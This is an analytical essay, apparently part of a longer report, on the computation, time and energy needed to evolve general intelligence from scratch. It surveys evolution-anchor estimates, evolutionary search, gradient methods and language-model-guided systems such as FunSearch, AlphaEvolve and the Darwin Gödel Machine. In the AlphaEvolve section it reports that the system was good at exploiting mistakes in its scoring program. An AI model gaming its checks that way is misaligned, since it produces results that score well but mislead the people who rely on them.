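| Cotra, 10^41 FLOP | 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^26 | 10^16 |
| Erdil's energy limit, 10^45 FLOP | 10^40 | 10^35 | 10^30 | 10^20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons, 3 × 10^51 FLOP | 3 × 10^46 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^36 | 3 × 10^26 |

A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is not credible. It would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^16 FLOP, which an Nvidia A100 could perform in about half a minute and a human brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, performs in ten seconds. The search would have to evolve a generally intelligent program, test it and recognise it with less computation than Koza's group used to evolve one circuit.

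A saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes more sense from the highest starting point, where it leaves 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a large AI training run. But ten of those orders come from simulating neurons with the simplest model instead of the most detailed one, a change Cotra's estimate already includes. Only the other 15 would have to come from a better search.

The computation needed to test candidates limits the saving further. If even one candidate needs a simulated childhood of 20 years at the brain's speed, that test alone takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the saving from 10^41 FLOP can't exceed about 17 orders of magnitude. If a million candidates need one, the limit is about 11. If the search space were as easy as OneMax, where every correct bit raises the score, evolving 5 × 10^8 bits would take 3 × 10^10 evaluations. If each evaluation included a childhood, the total would be 2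 × 10^34 FLOP, a saving of less than seven orders of magnitude.

These limits would be weaker if a program could think with fewer operations than a brain. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is confident that one could. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain can take at most about 100 sequential steps in half a second and has to do most things in parallel. A computer can perform a billion sequential steps in a second. A fast serial machine can simulate a slow parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse is often impossible, so some tasks should take a computer far fewer operations.

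The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much less work would be needed. Yudkowsky adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. That figure concerns the energy per operation, and a brain could waste energy while using its operations well. If a program needed a thousand times fewer operations than a brain, each limit above would rise a thousandfold. Testing most candidates for less time would also help, provided the shorter tests still selected the right ones.

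Designers could therefore cut Cotra's figure by 15 orders of magnitude only if very few candidates need a long test, or if intelligent programs need far less computation than brains. Cutting it by five to ten orders of magnitude would take less optimistic assumptions, but nobody has demonstrated that either.

### Evolving a learner instead of a finished mind

The adult human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stores only one bit, an adult holds about 10^8 times Worden's estimate of the genetic information for the brain. People acquire most of the difference by learning, so a search for a learner has to find much less information than a search for an educated adult.

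The computer scientist Jeff Clune built a research programme on this idea. His 2019 paper *AI-GAs* proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would start simple and produce general intelligence with little human design. One part of the system would search for neural network structures, another would search for learning rules, and a third would invent the tasks the networks train on. Clune expects such a system to need a great deal of computation, but thinks it might succeed sooner than researchers who try to discover every component of intelligence by hand and then combine them.

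The task-inventing part addresses one of the inefficiencies on Shulman and Bostrom's list. Clune and colleagues tried it in a 2019 system called POET, in which simulated two-legged walkers crossed obstacle courses. POET made new courses by altering old ones, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and moved a walker to another course when it did better there than the walker already on it. Some walkers learned to complete courses that the researchers could not solve by training directly on them. POET produced its own progression of tests, but the researchers had decided in advance that every test would be an obstacle course.

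Evolving a program that learns does not by itself lower the evolution anchor's estimate of the computation needed. The animals in Cotra's total also learned throughout their lives, and their genomes never had to specify every synapse. Designers save computation only if they supply a learning method that evolution had to discover, or one that learns faster than animals do.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he rejects the view that people will write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one and does most of the design work, as evolution did for the brain. Existing experiments partly support him. When Google researchers evolved methods for learning by trial and error, their search chose only a formula to go inside a large body of human-written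 code. Real and colleagues came closer to Clune's picture with AutoML-Zero, which rediscovered backpropagation from basic mathematics, though only for very small networks.

If Byrnes is right about how people will build intelligent machines, evolution from scratch may never be the most efficient way to do it. Giving the search a good learning method would still reduce the computation it needs.

### Gradient descent instead of mutation

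Nearly all modern AI learns by gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates how each of a neural network's weights contributed to an error. The computer then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with more examples.

Mutation has to find those directions by trial. A programmer could measure the effect of each of a network's n weights by changing it alone and running the network again, which takes n extra runs. Backpropagation computes all n effects with about as much computation as two extra runs. For a network with a billion weights, one step of gradient descent therefore takes roughly 3 × 10^8 times less computation with backpropagation.

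Evolution strategies are meant to improve on changing one weight at a time. They change all the weights at random, test many variants, and move the network towards those that score well. But each test measures the slope in only one direction, and in a network with n weights, a random direction captures on average 1/n of the squared length of the gradient. If all directions matter equally, it takes about n tests to get as much guidance as backpropagation gives in one step.

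Measured differences are smaller than this. Researchers at OpenAI found that an evolution strategy could be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation at learning to recognise handwritten digits. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans et al., 2017) compared an evolution strategy with a standard gradient method on Atari video games. The evolution strategy needed three to ten times as much playing experience to match the gradient method, but only about a third as much computation for each unit of experience, so its total computation ranged from about the same to about three times as much.

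The gap is small on Atari because the gradient method gets little information there. In digit recognition, each picture comes with the right answer, and backpropagation can trace the error to each weight. In a game, the computer gets only the score, perhaps long after the move that earned it, and has to estimate the gradient from noisy trials. Natural selection is more like the game, because you can't tell from an animal's number of offspring which connection in its brain was wrong.

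A designer can therefore get the large saving only by replacing a test that gives one score with a task that gives many correct answers to learn from, such as prediction. A program that tries to predict what it will see next is corrected at every moment, without a teacher. A program may not learn everything from prediction that it would from having to survive, but prediction could replace much of the blind search for useful perception and memory.

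The number of weights in a network can also be a poor guide to how hard they are to improve. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to adjust every weight in language models with billions of weights, testing only 30 variants at each step. It outperformed standard gradient methods on some reasoning tasks. However, those models had already gone through ordinary training, and many different small changes can improve a network that already works, which is not the case for a network with random weights.

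Gradient descent also shares some of evolution's weaknesses. It needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, but changing one instruction in a program usually has an abrupt effect. It struggles with parity for much the same reason selection does. It also cannot choose the network's overall design, which someone has to supply or evolve.

It may be best to evolve the design and train each candidate by gradient descent during its evaluation. This still counts as evolving a program from scratch if the first programs are trivial and the total includes the compute used for training. The experiments suggest that this approach could save up to about three orders of magnitude on learning where detailed corrections are available, and perhaps none where they aren't. For very large networks, the formula implies savings of eight or more orders of magnitude, but nobody has measured savings that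 large.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

Designers could also replace random mutation with a language model that writes the new programs. In language-model-guided evolution, the computer gives the model some of the best programs so far and prompts it to improve on them. The computer then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the population if the score is high enough. Selection works as before, but the new programs come from a model trained on an enormous amount of human code.

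Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, showed that this could produce new mathematics. One of its problems was to find the largest possible cap set, a collection of grid points with no three in a line, in a given number of dimensions. Researchers supplied a program that built sets point by point, and FunSearch evolved the part that chose which point to try next. After about a million proposals, it found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

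Evolution without a language model achieves far less with a similar number of tests. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, PushGP never even evolved a program that could reverse the longer words in a sentence. The problems differ too much for an exact comparison, but a random change to a program usually breaks it, while a language model's suggestion usually runs and often makes sense.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It can edit whole files of code, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function, and its developers say it needs thousands of proposals rather than millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dated from 1969. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. It also wrote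 a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

In a larger trial on 67 problems, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting mistakes in the scoring program. With a better source of proposals, the search more quickly finds whatever scores well, including solutions that exploit such mistakes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, evolves the software around a language model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Its candidates are coding agents, programs that give a model tools for reading and editing files. Each agent can rewrite its own code to produce a child, and the system keeps a varied archive of agents because a mediocre one may have better descendants than the current leader. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems that the best agent solved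 rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On another set of programming tasks, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Later systems have continued to reduce the number of tests or to let the search change more of itself.

| System | Programs or agents proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | About 1 million | Cap set of 512 points, up from 496 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Thousands | 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 complex grids, down from 49 |
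| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | About 80 | 50 per cent of software problems solved, up from 20 |
| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | About 150 | Slightly better packing of 26 circles in a square than AlphaEvolve's |
| TTT-Discover (2026) | About 25,600 per problem | Improved bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős |

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe TTT-Discover, which also trains the language model on its own attempts during the search so that its proposals improve. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, lets agents rewrite both themselves and the procedure that produces new agents.

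The falling counts in the table don't measure how much computation evolution from scratch could save, because they leave out the computation used to train the language model. TTT-Discover used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that performs about 10^10 FLOP to produce each token, or fragment of text. If each of the 25,600 proposals had 20,000 tokens, writing them all took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI says training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which could perform up to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Even if the processors ran at a third of full speed, training took several hundred thousand times as much computation as writing the proposals.

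Even if we counted the compute used to train the model, this would not be a search from scratch, because the model learned from text by people who could already reason and program. The search therefore begins with sorting methods, mathematical tricks and a good idea of what sensible programs look like. Evolution and thousands of years of culture produced that knowledge, and the search uses it without anyone having to simulate the many human lives behind it.

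A search from scratch could still use a model to propose changes if it trained the model on its own results. The model would start with random weights and learn during the run which changes tend to help. DeepMind's AlphaZero did something similar with board games in 2017. It started with random play and no human games, and became stronger at Go than programs that had learned from human experts. But Go has simple rules, a clear winner and, when a program plays itself, an opponent that improves at the same rate as the player. A search for general intelligence would need tests with the same advantages before the model could learn anything from its early programs.

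### Is the evolution anchor an upper limit?

Cotra's forecast uses the anchor as a soft upper bound on the computation people would need to build transformative AI. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the reasoning, evolution produced human intelligence, and human-designed architectures and optimisation methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, so people shouldn't need more computation than evolution used. Cotra gave the anchor a 10 per cent weight in the final forecast.

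Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation that published the forecast, defends this use of it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He says that by the time people could afford the expensive route, somebody would probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. On this view, the forecast does not assume that anyone will take the expensive route, and a discovery that makes AI cheaper does not undermine the bound, because it only brings the true cost further below it.

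Yudkowsky objects that the amount of computation required depends on how well people understand intelligence, and that nobody knows what the relationship is. A civilisation that understood intelligence well might need less computation than a brain uses, while one that understood it poorly might fail with any amount because the method it scaled up might not work. In 2021 he suspected that making the language models of the time larger would stop improving them not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

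Later events have counted against that suspicion. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that the trends have mostly continued and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The largest break he identifies came in 2024, when models began to use more computation while working on a problem. Yudkowsky could reply that this went beyond the exact method he was discussing. His general point also still holds, because success in scaling up one method doesn't guarantee that another will work.

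In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky accepted that evolving an AI would eventually work, though it might take a Moon-sized computer simulating a quintillion planets. If simulating each planet took as much computation as the evolution anchor, a quintillion (10^18) of them would take 10^59 FLOP, which is too high a bound to be of practical use.

Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argues that the anchor could be too low because evolution searched a larger space of designs than AI researchers do. Signals in a brain flow backwards as well as forwards, its connections change over a lifetime, and the rules governing its activity seem more complicated than those in artificial networks. If general intelligence depends on such features, a more efficient search over simpler networks would not find it. Lin suggests estimating the size of the space that evolution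 searched, then working out how much computation various search methods would need. Trying every design in turn would give one possible upper limit.

Her concern is reasonable, but that limit would be far too high to be useful, for the same reason that trying every program is hopeless. Lin also thinks transformative AI may need a more efficient method than deep learning, and can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much more than 30 years.

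Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thinks the anchor is too high. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he argues that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that human knowledge lets AI systems skip large parts of evolution. He cuts the anchor's weight from 10 to 3 per cent. His arguments are a good reason to expect that people will build intelligent machines with less than 10^41 FLOP. They matter much less for evolution from scratch, which can let candidates learn by gradient descent but by definition can't start with human knowledge.

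These disagreements arise partly because the sources address different questions. Cotra and Karnofsky ask how much computation people would need if they could use any method. The bound looks fairly strong for that question, because engineers can abandon evolution when they find a better method. A search from scratch has fewer alternatives. Nobody has shown that artificial evolution is as efficient as natural evolution, and in experiments so far it has stopped producing new abilities much sooner. The total also leaves out luck, and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that it leaves out everything except neurons. For evolution from scratch, 10^41 FLOP is a central estimate that could be too high or too low.

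### What the models of 2025 and 2026 add

Since Cotra's report, AI designers have reduced the computation they need faster than Cotra expected. Starting from a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Alexander reports that the real figure for leading models has been about 200 per cent, or a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, designers need a tenth of the computation for the same result after roughly two years. The image study was a poor guide because progress had slowed on an easy task, while the hardest tasks still left plenty of room to improve.

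This rate does not apply to evolution from scratch because it measures improvements a large industry made to gradient-trained models. Many of those improvements have no equivalent in program evolution. PushGP also improved, but its success rate on its first benchmark suite less than doubled in five years.

Training budgets have also grown. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times as much as GPT-4. That is still more than 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

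With that amount of computation, developers have built systems that can do many kinds of skilled work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the figure at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. These are mostly software tasks, and a model that can do them might still fail at others that people find easy.

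People disagree about whether any of these models is generally intelligent. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models already are, because we don't expect an intelligent person to be perfect or to know everything. Alexander, writing the same year, treats artificial general intelligence as not yet built. By the definition used here, one persistent weakness could disqualify a model that beats people at most things.

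If Chen and colleagues are right, designers have already reached general intelligence with about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than the anchor, with the help of human text. Otherwise, the size of the saving is still unknown, because the missing abilities could require one more round of training or a method nobody has found.

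## How long would it take on present and future computers?

The requirement could be as low as 10^26 FLOP, if designers cut the evolution anchor by 15 orders of magnitude, or as high as 10^51 FLOP, if the search has to simulate the world's nervous systems in the greatest detail. To convert these totals into years, we divide them by the amount of computation a machine can do in a year. We can do this for the fastest supercomputer, the largest AI data centre and, as an extreme case, every AI chip in the world working on the same search.

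### The machines of late 2026

The fastest supercomputer is LineShine, in Shenzhen. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives its speed on the standard benchmark as 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP a year. This speed is about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than most neural networks need, and LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast when it can use less precise ones.

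AI data centres are much faster, because their chips specialise in multiplying large grids of low-precision numbers. Analysts measure their computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. Specifications in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* imply that an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Real programs fall short of the peak, so we assume chips run at a third of it, which gives 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent.

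The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that Colossus 2 and the second-largest site together have 2.12 million H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 must have more than 1.06 million. If it has 1.2 million, it can perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP a year.

To estimate the whole world's AI computing capacity, we have to combine two sources. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies that manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's work, says that peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which makes about 31 million by mid-2026. Installation typically takes a few months, so most of them should be running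 by late 2026. At a third of their peak speed, 31 million H100-equivalents perform 10^22 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year.

| Computation needed | LineShine | Colossus 2 | All the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 17 months | 3 days | 3 hours |
| 10^31 FLOP | 140,000 years | 800 years | 30 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 14 billion years | 80 million years | 3 million years |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution anchor) | 1.4 × 10^15 years | 8 × 10^12 years | 3 × 10^11 years |
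| 10^51 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 years | 8 × 10^22 years | 3 × 10^21 years |

The evolution anchor would take all the AI chips in the world more than twenty times the age of the universe. Designers would have to cut the computation by ten orders of magnitude, to 10^31 FLOP, to finish within a working lifetime, and the search would still occupy every chip for 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. An organisation with a tenth of the total would need 300 years for even the reduced search.

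The time needed also depends on how long each candidate is tested. A simulated childhood of 20 years at the speed of a human brain takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the world's AI chips could run about 500,000 childhoods a year. Giving one to each of 10^11 candidates would take 200,000 years.

A given number of operations would probably take longer than these times, because AI chips are poorly suited to evolving programs. The chips approach their peak speed when they apply the same weights to many inputs at once. The candidates in an evolving population all differ, so a chip has to fetch a different program or set of weights from memory for each one. Programs full of loops and branches, like the ones PushGP evolves, are better suited to ordinary processors.

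Speed also depends on the task in mainstream AI. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even this more careful measure can be optimistic, since one recent Nvidia chip reached only about half its calculated speed in a test with a real model. If chips ran evolved programs at 1 per cent of their peak speed instead of a third, every time in the last two columns would be about 33 times as long.

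Other errors in the inputs hardly matter, because adjacent rows of the table differ by a factor of at least 100,000. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, for example, are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

### If computers keep getting faster

No one would run a search for 300 billion years on the chips of 2026. Suppose the machines can do C operations in the first year and their capacity multiplies by g every year. After n years they will have done

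C × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1)) = C × (g^n − 1) / (g − 1)

Setting this equal to the requirement R and solving for n gives

n = log(1 + R × (g − 1) / C) / log g

For the evolution anchor, R/C is 10^41 divided by 3 × 10^29, or 3.3 × 10^11, so the search would take about 330 billion years at constant capacity. If capacity doubles every year, g is 2 and n is about 38, so the search would take about 38 years, provided the doubling continues that long.

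The table applies the formula to the world's AI chips at three growth rates. The slowest, 30 per cent a year, is roughly the growth we would see if spending stayed flat, because Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. The fastest, 2.6-fold a year, is the growth rate over the year to mid-2026.

| Computation needed | 30% growth a year | Doubling every year | 2.6-fold growth a year |
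|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 9 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 53 years | 22 years | 16 years |
| 10^41 FLOP | 97 years | 38 years | 28 years |
| 10^51 FLOP | 184 years | 72 years | 52 years |

If computing capacity doubles every year, a requirement ten times larger adds only 3.3 years, so the difference between estimates of 10^41 and 10^45 FLOP for evolution adds 13 years. The growth rate matters more, since 10^41 FLOP takes nearly 60 years longer if capacity grows by 30 per cent a year instead of doubling.

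Starting early would also make little difference. With annual doubling, about half of the work gets done in the final year. Waiting ten years to start the search would delay its finish by about a tenth of a second, because so little of the total work would be done in those ten years.

AI computing capacity has recently more than doubled each year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it would reach 10^41 FLOP in 23 years. The largest machines have grown at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and Epoch AI says the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

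There are already signs that this won't last. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further since, but this apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Money is the more immediate limit. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Leading developers have quadrupled their computing each year partly by taking a growing share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 per cent of the world's computing and grow a third faster than the total would have about 80 per cent within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more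 than double its spending every year. Spending that started at 1 per cent of the present world economy and doubled every year would exceed the whole of it in seven years.

The end of the 38-year schedule is even harder to imagine. After 38 doublings, the world would have 8 × 10^18 H100-equivalents, or about a billion for every person alive today. Chips would have to become enormously cheaper and more energy-efficient.

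### How much energy would it take?

OpenAI's figures give a good idea of how much energy AI computing uses at present. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a total of over 10 gigawatts for the world's AI chips, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The two figures are consistent because a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it.

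An H100-equivalent that draws 1.1 kilowatts and runs at a third of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A human brain performs about 170 times as many per joule, if it runs at the 10^15 FLOP/s that Cotra assumes.

The evolution anchor would therefore take 3 × 10^29 joules at present efficiency. In 2010 the world used 539 exajoules (5.39 × 10^20 joules) of energy from all sources, so the search would take about 600 million years of world energy use at that rate. It would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in 80,000 years. World energy use has grown since 2010, but not by enough to matter here.

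Better chips could use far less energy, but Landauer's principle sets a minimum unless they can avoid erasing information. With Forethought's figure of about 10 erasures per operation, a perfect chip at room temperature could do 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 10^8 times as many as today's chips. For both kinds of chip, the table shows how long the world, at its 2010 rate of energy use, would take to use the energy needed.

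| Computation needed | At present efficiency | At the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 20 seconds | Less than a microsecond |
| 10^31 FLOP | 3 weeks | 0.02 seconds |
| 10^36 FLOP | 6,000 years | 28 minutes |
| 10^41 FLOP | 600 million years | 5 years |
| 10^51 FLOP | 6 × 10^18 years | 50 billion years |

Physical limits rule out finishing a search the size of the evolution anchor on the 38-year schedule unless people produce much more energy, though they don't rule out the search itself. With annual doubling, the final year's work alone would use nearly three times as much energy as the world used in 2010, even on perfect chips. Today's chips would need about 40,000 times the energy in all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year.

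We can estimate a schedule that respects these limits. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing grew about 17-fold and its power capacity about 9.5-fold, so its efficiency improved by roughly 34 per cent a year. At that rate, efficiency would reach the Landauer limit in about 63 years. A search that used the world's entire 2010 energy supply throughout would reach 10^41 FLOP about three years after that. With 1 per cent of that supply it would take almost 600 years, because most of the computing would happen after efficiency had stopped improving. Two years of data from one company are a poor basis for a 60-year trend, and engineers may never get close to the limit. But the calculation suggests that 38 years is optimistic even if money is no constraint.

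Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics, had already suspected that energy would rule out the evolutionary approach. He wrote *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (Robohub, 2014) to counter the view that artificial evolution would soon lead to machines more intelligent than people, and quotes Chalmers as an example of that view. He estimates that simulating and testing one candidate with a nervous system as complex as a person's would take 0.1 exajoules. He then multiplies this by a million to account for population size, the number of generations, the other species that would have to evolve alongside, and the many runs that would fail. The total is 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of world energy use.

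By today's standards, Winfield's figure of 0.1 exajoules per test looks too high, and his million tests are far too few. At present efficiency, 0.1 exajoules would power 3 × 10^28 FLOP, enough to simulate about 50,000 childhoods of 20 years each. He calls the figure of a million tests very optimistic, and PushGP can use more than that in one run on a beginner's programming exercise. If each test were one simulated childhood at present efficiency, it would take about 2 × 10^12 joules, and 200 years of world energy use would be enough for 5 × 10^10 tests. That would be enough tests if intelligence were as easy to evolve as OneMax, but far too few if it were much harder.

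Winfield also argues that, besides supplying the energy, researchers would need to build whole ecosystems of artificial creatures that evolve together. He suggests looking for a law that relates the complexity of a creature's nervous system to the energy needed to compute it. Such a law would help fill the largest gap in his estimate, since he had to guess how much the energy per test grows from simple virtual creatures to people.

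### The time that more machines can't save

However many processors a search has, it can't finish sooner than the number of generations multiplied by the length of one evaluation.

| Number of generations | One millisecond each | One second each | One day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 (fastest rate for 5 × 10^8 bits, with recombination) | 22 seconds | 6 hours | 60 years |
| 10^9 (our ancestors since nervous systems appeared, at most) | 12 days | 32 years | 2.7 million years |
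| 10^12 (all life on Earth) | 32 years | 32,000 years | 2.7 billion years |

A millisecond is long enough to test a short program on a few examples, but much too short to educate a mind. At 200 sequential steps a second, a brain goes through about 1.3 × 10^11 steps in 20 years of learning. A computer that took a billion steps a second could simulate those 20 years in about two minutes, but to do the 6 × 10^23 operations in that time, it would need half of the world's AI chips for a single candidate.

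It would also need to pass signals between those chips after every step, which takes longer than a billionth of a second. If each step took a microsecond, a childhood would last about 35 hours and use about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The world's AI chips could then run about 2,000 candidates at a time and complete 250 generations a year. Evolving 5 × 10^8 bits at the fastest rate in the table would take about 88 years, and 10^9 generations would take 4 million years. Buying more chips would allow a larger population but would not shorten either time.

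Only the later generations would need such long tests. If a search ran 10^9 generations that each took a millisecond, then 1,000 with full childhoods, the short ones would take 12 days and the long ones four years. But nobody knows whether the last 1,000 generations would turn the winners of millisecond tests into general learners.

### Can a larger population replace generations?

In the example problem LeadingOnes, a bit counts only if every earlier bit is right. For 5 × 10^8 bits, testing one mutated copy at a time takes about 2 × 10^17 tests, or 7 billion years at one second per test.

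Now suppose the computer tests 1.4 billion mutated copies at once and keeps the best. Each copy has at least a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of correcting the next bit without damaging earlier ones, so most generations contain an improvement. Each improvement gains two bits on average, because the bit after the corrected one is often right already. The search needs about 300 million generations, which take ten years at one second each. The larger population makes the search much faster, with only about twice as many evaluations as before.

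Making the population even larger would hardly help. Correcting two wrong bits in the same generation would require about half a billion times as many copies, because a single copy would have to contain both corrections.

The limits on information suggest much the same. For 5 × 10^8 bits, keeping only the best candidate in a million instead of the better half cuts the number of generations 20-fold, from 500 million to 25 million, but raises the number of candidates 25,000-fold, from about 10^9 to 2.5 × 10^13. Even if a programmer used all 10^31 evaluations in the evolution anchor to select more strictly, the search would need about 6 million generations.

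Recombination is a better way to use a large population because it can combine improvements that different candidates found at the same time. The rate of 22,000 generations depends on recombination. But this only helps if the improvements work together, and in programs they often don't.

The most efficient population is therefore just large enough that nearly every generation contains an improvement. If only one mutation in 10^15 helps, a search could make good use of 10^15 processors. But if a search is already improving in every generation, a thousand times more chips won't help much.

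### What happened to earlier forecasts

In 2010, Koza expected computing power to double every 18 months, which would mean about 1,600-fold growth by 2026. He predicted that this growth would bring an "increasing flow of human-competitive results", and more intricate ones. AI computing has grown much faster than he assumed. At Emberson's rate of 3.3-fold a year, it grew more than a hundredfold in the four years after 2022. The hardware therefore exists for much larger searches than Koza's, but researchers who evolve programs from scratch are still working on short programs.

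Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that even another century of Moore's law would not provide enough computing power to repeat natural evolution by straightforward simulation. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for the growth of computing power in general. The supercomputer LineShine is about 220 times as fast as the K computer was when they published, so supercomputer speed has doubled about every 1.8 years. A century at that rate would take the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s to about 5 × 10^32. Simulating a billion years of neurons in one year would take 10^34 FLOP/s even with the simplest neuron model, so on this evidence they were right.

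Their judgment looks less secure if we count all the world's AI chips as one machine. Running at a third of their peak speed, those chips perform about 10^22 FLOP/s, a million times as much as the K computer. If their total speed doubled every year, it would reach 10^34 FLOP/s in about 40 years, well within the century. But past growth came mostly from buying more chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

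Cotra's 10 per cent weight, from 2020, is the probability that building transformative AI would take about as much computation as evolution used. In 2022 Cotra moved the median date for such AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because ordinary training on short tasks had come to seem more likely to be enough. This made the evolution anchor less relevant to the forecast, but it gave no new reason to think that evolution itself would be quicker.

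If the computation used to train the largest language models kept growing at its recent rate, a single training run would still reach the anchor of 10^41 FLOP between 2045 and 2050. Epoch AI estimates that this computation grows by a factor of four to five each year, though data after early 2025 are limited. Grok 4, the starting point for this extrapolation, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. At present efficiency, the 10^41 FLOP run would need 600 million years of the world's energy.
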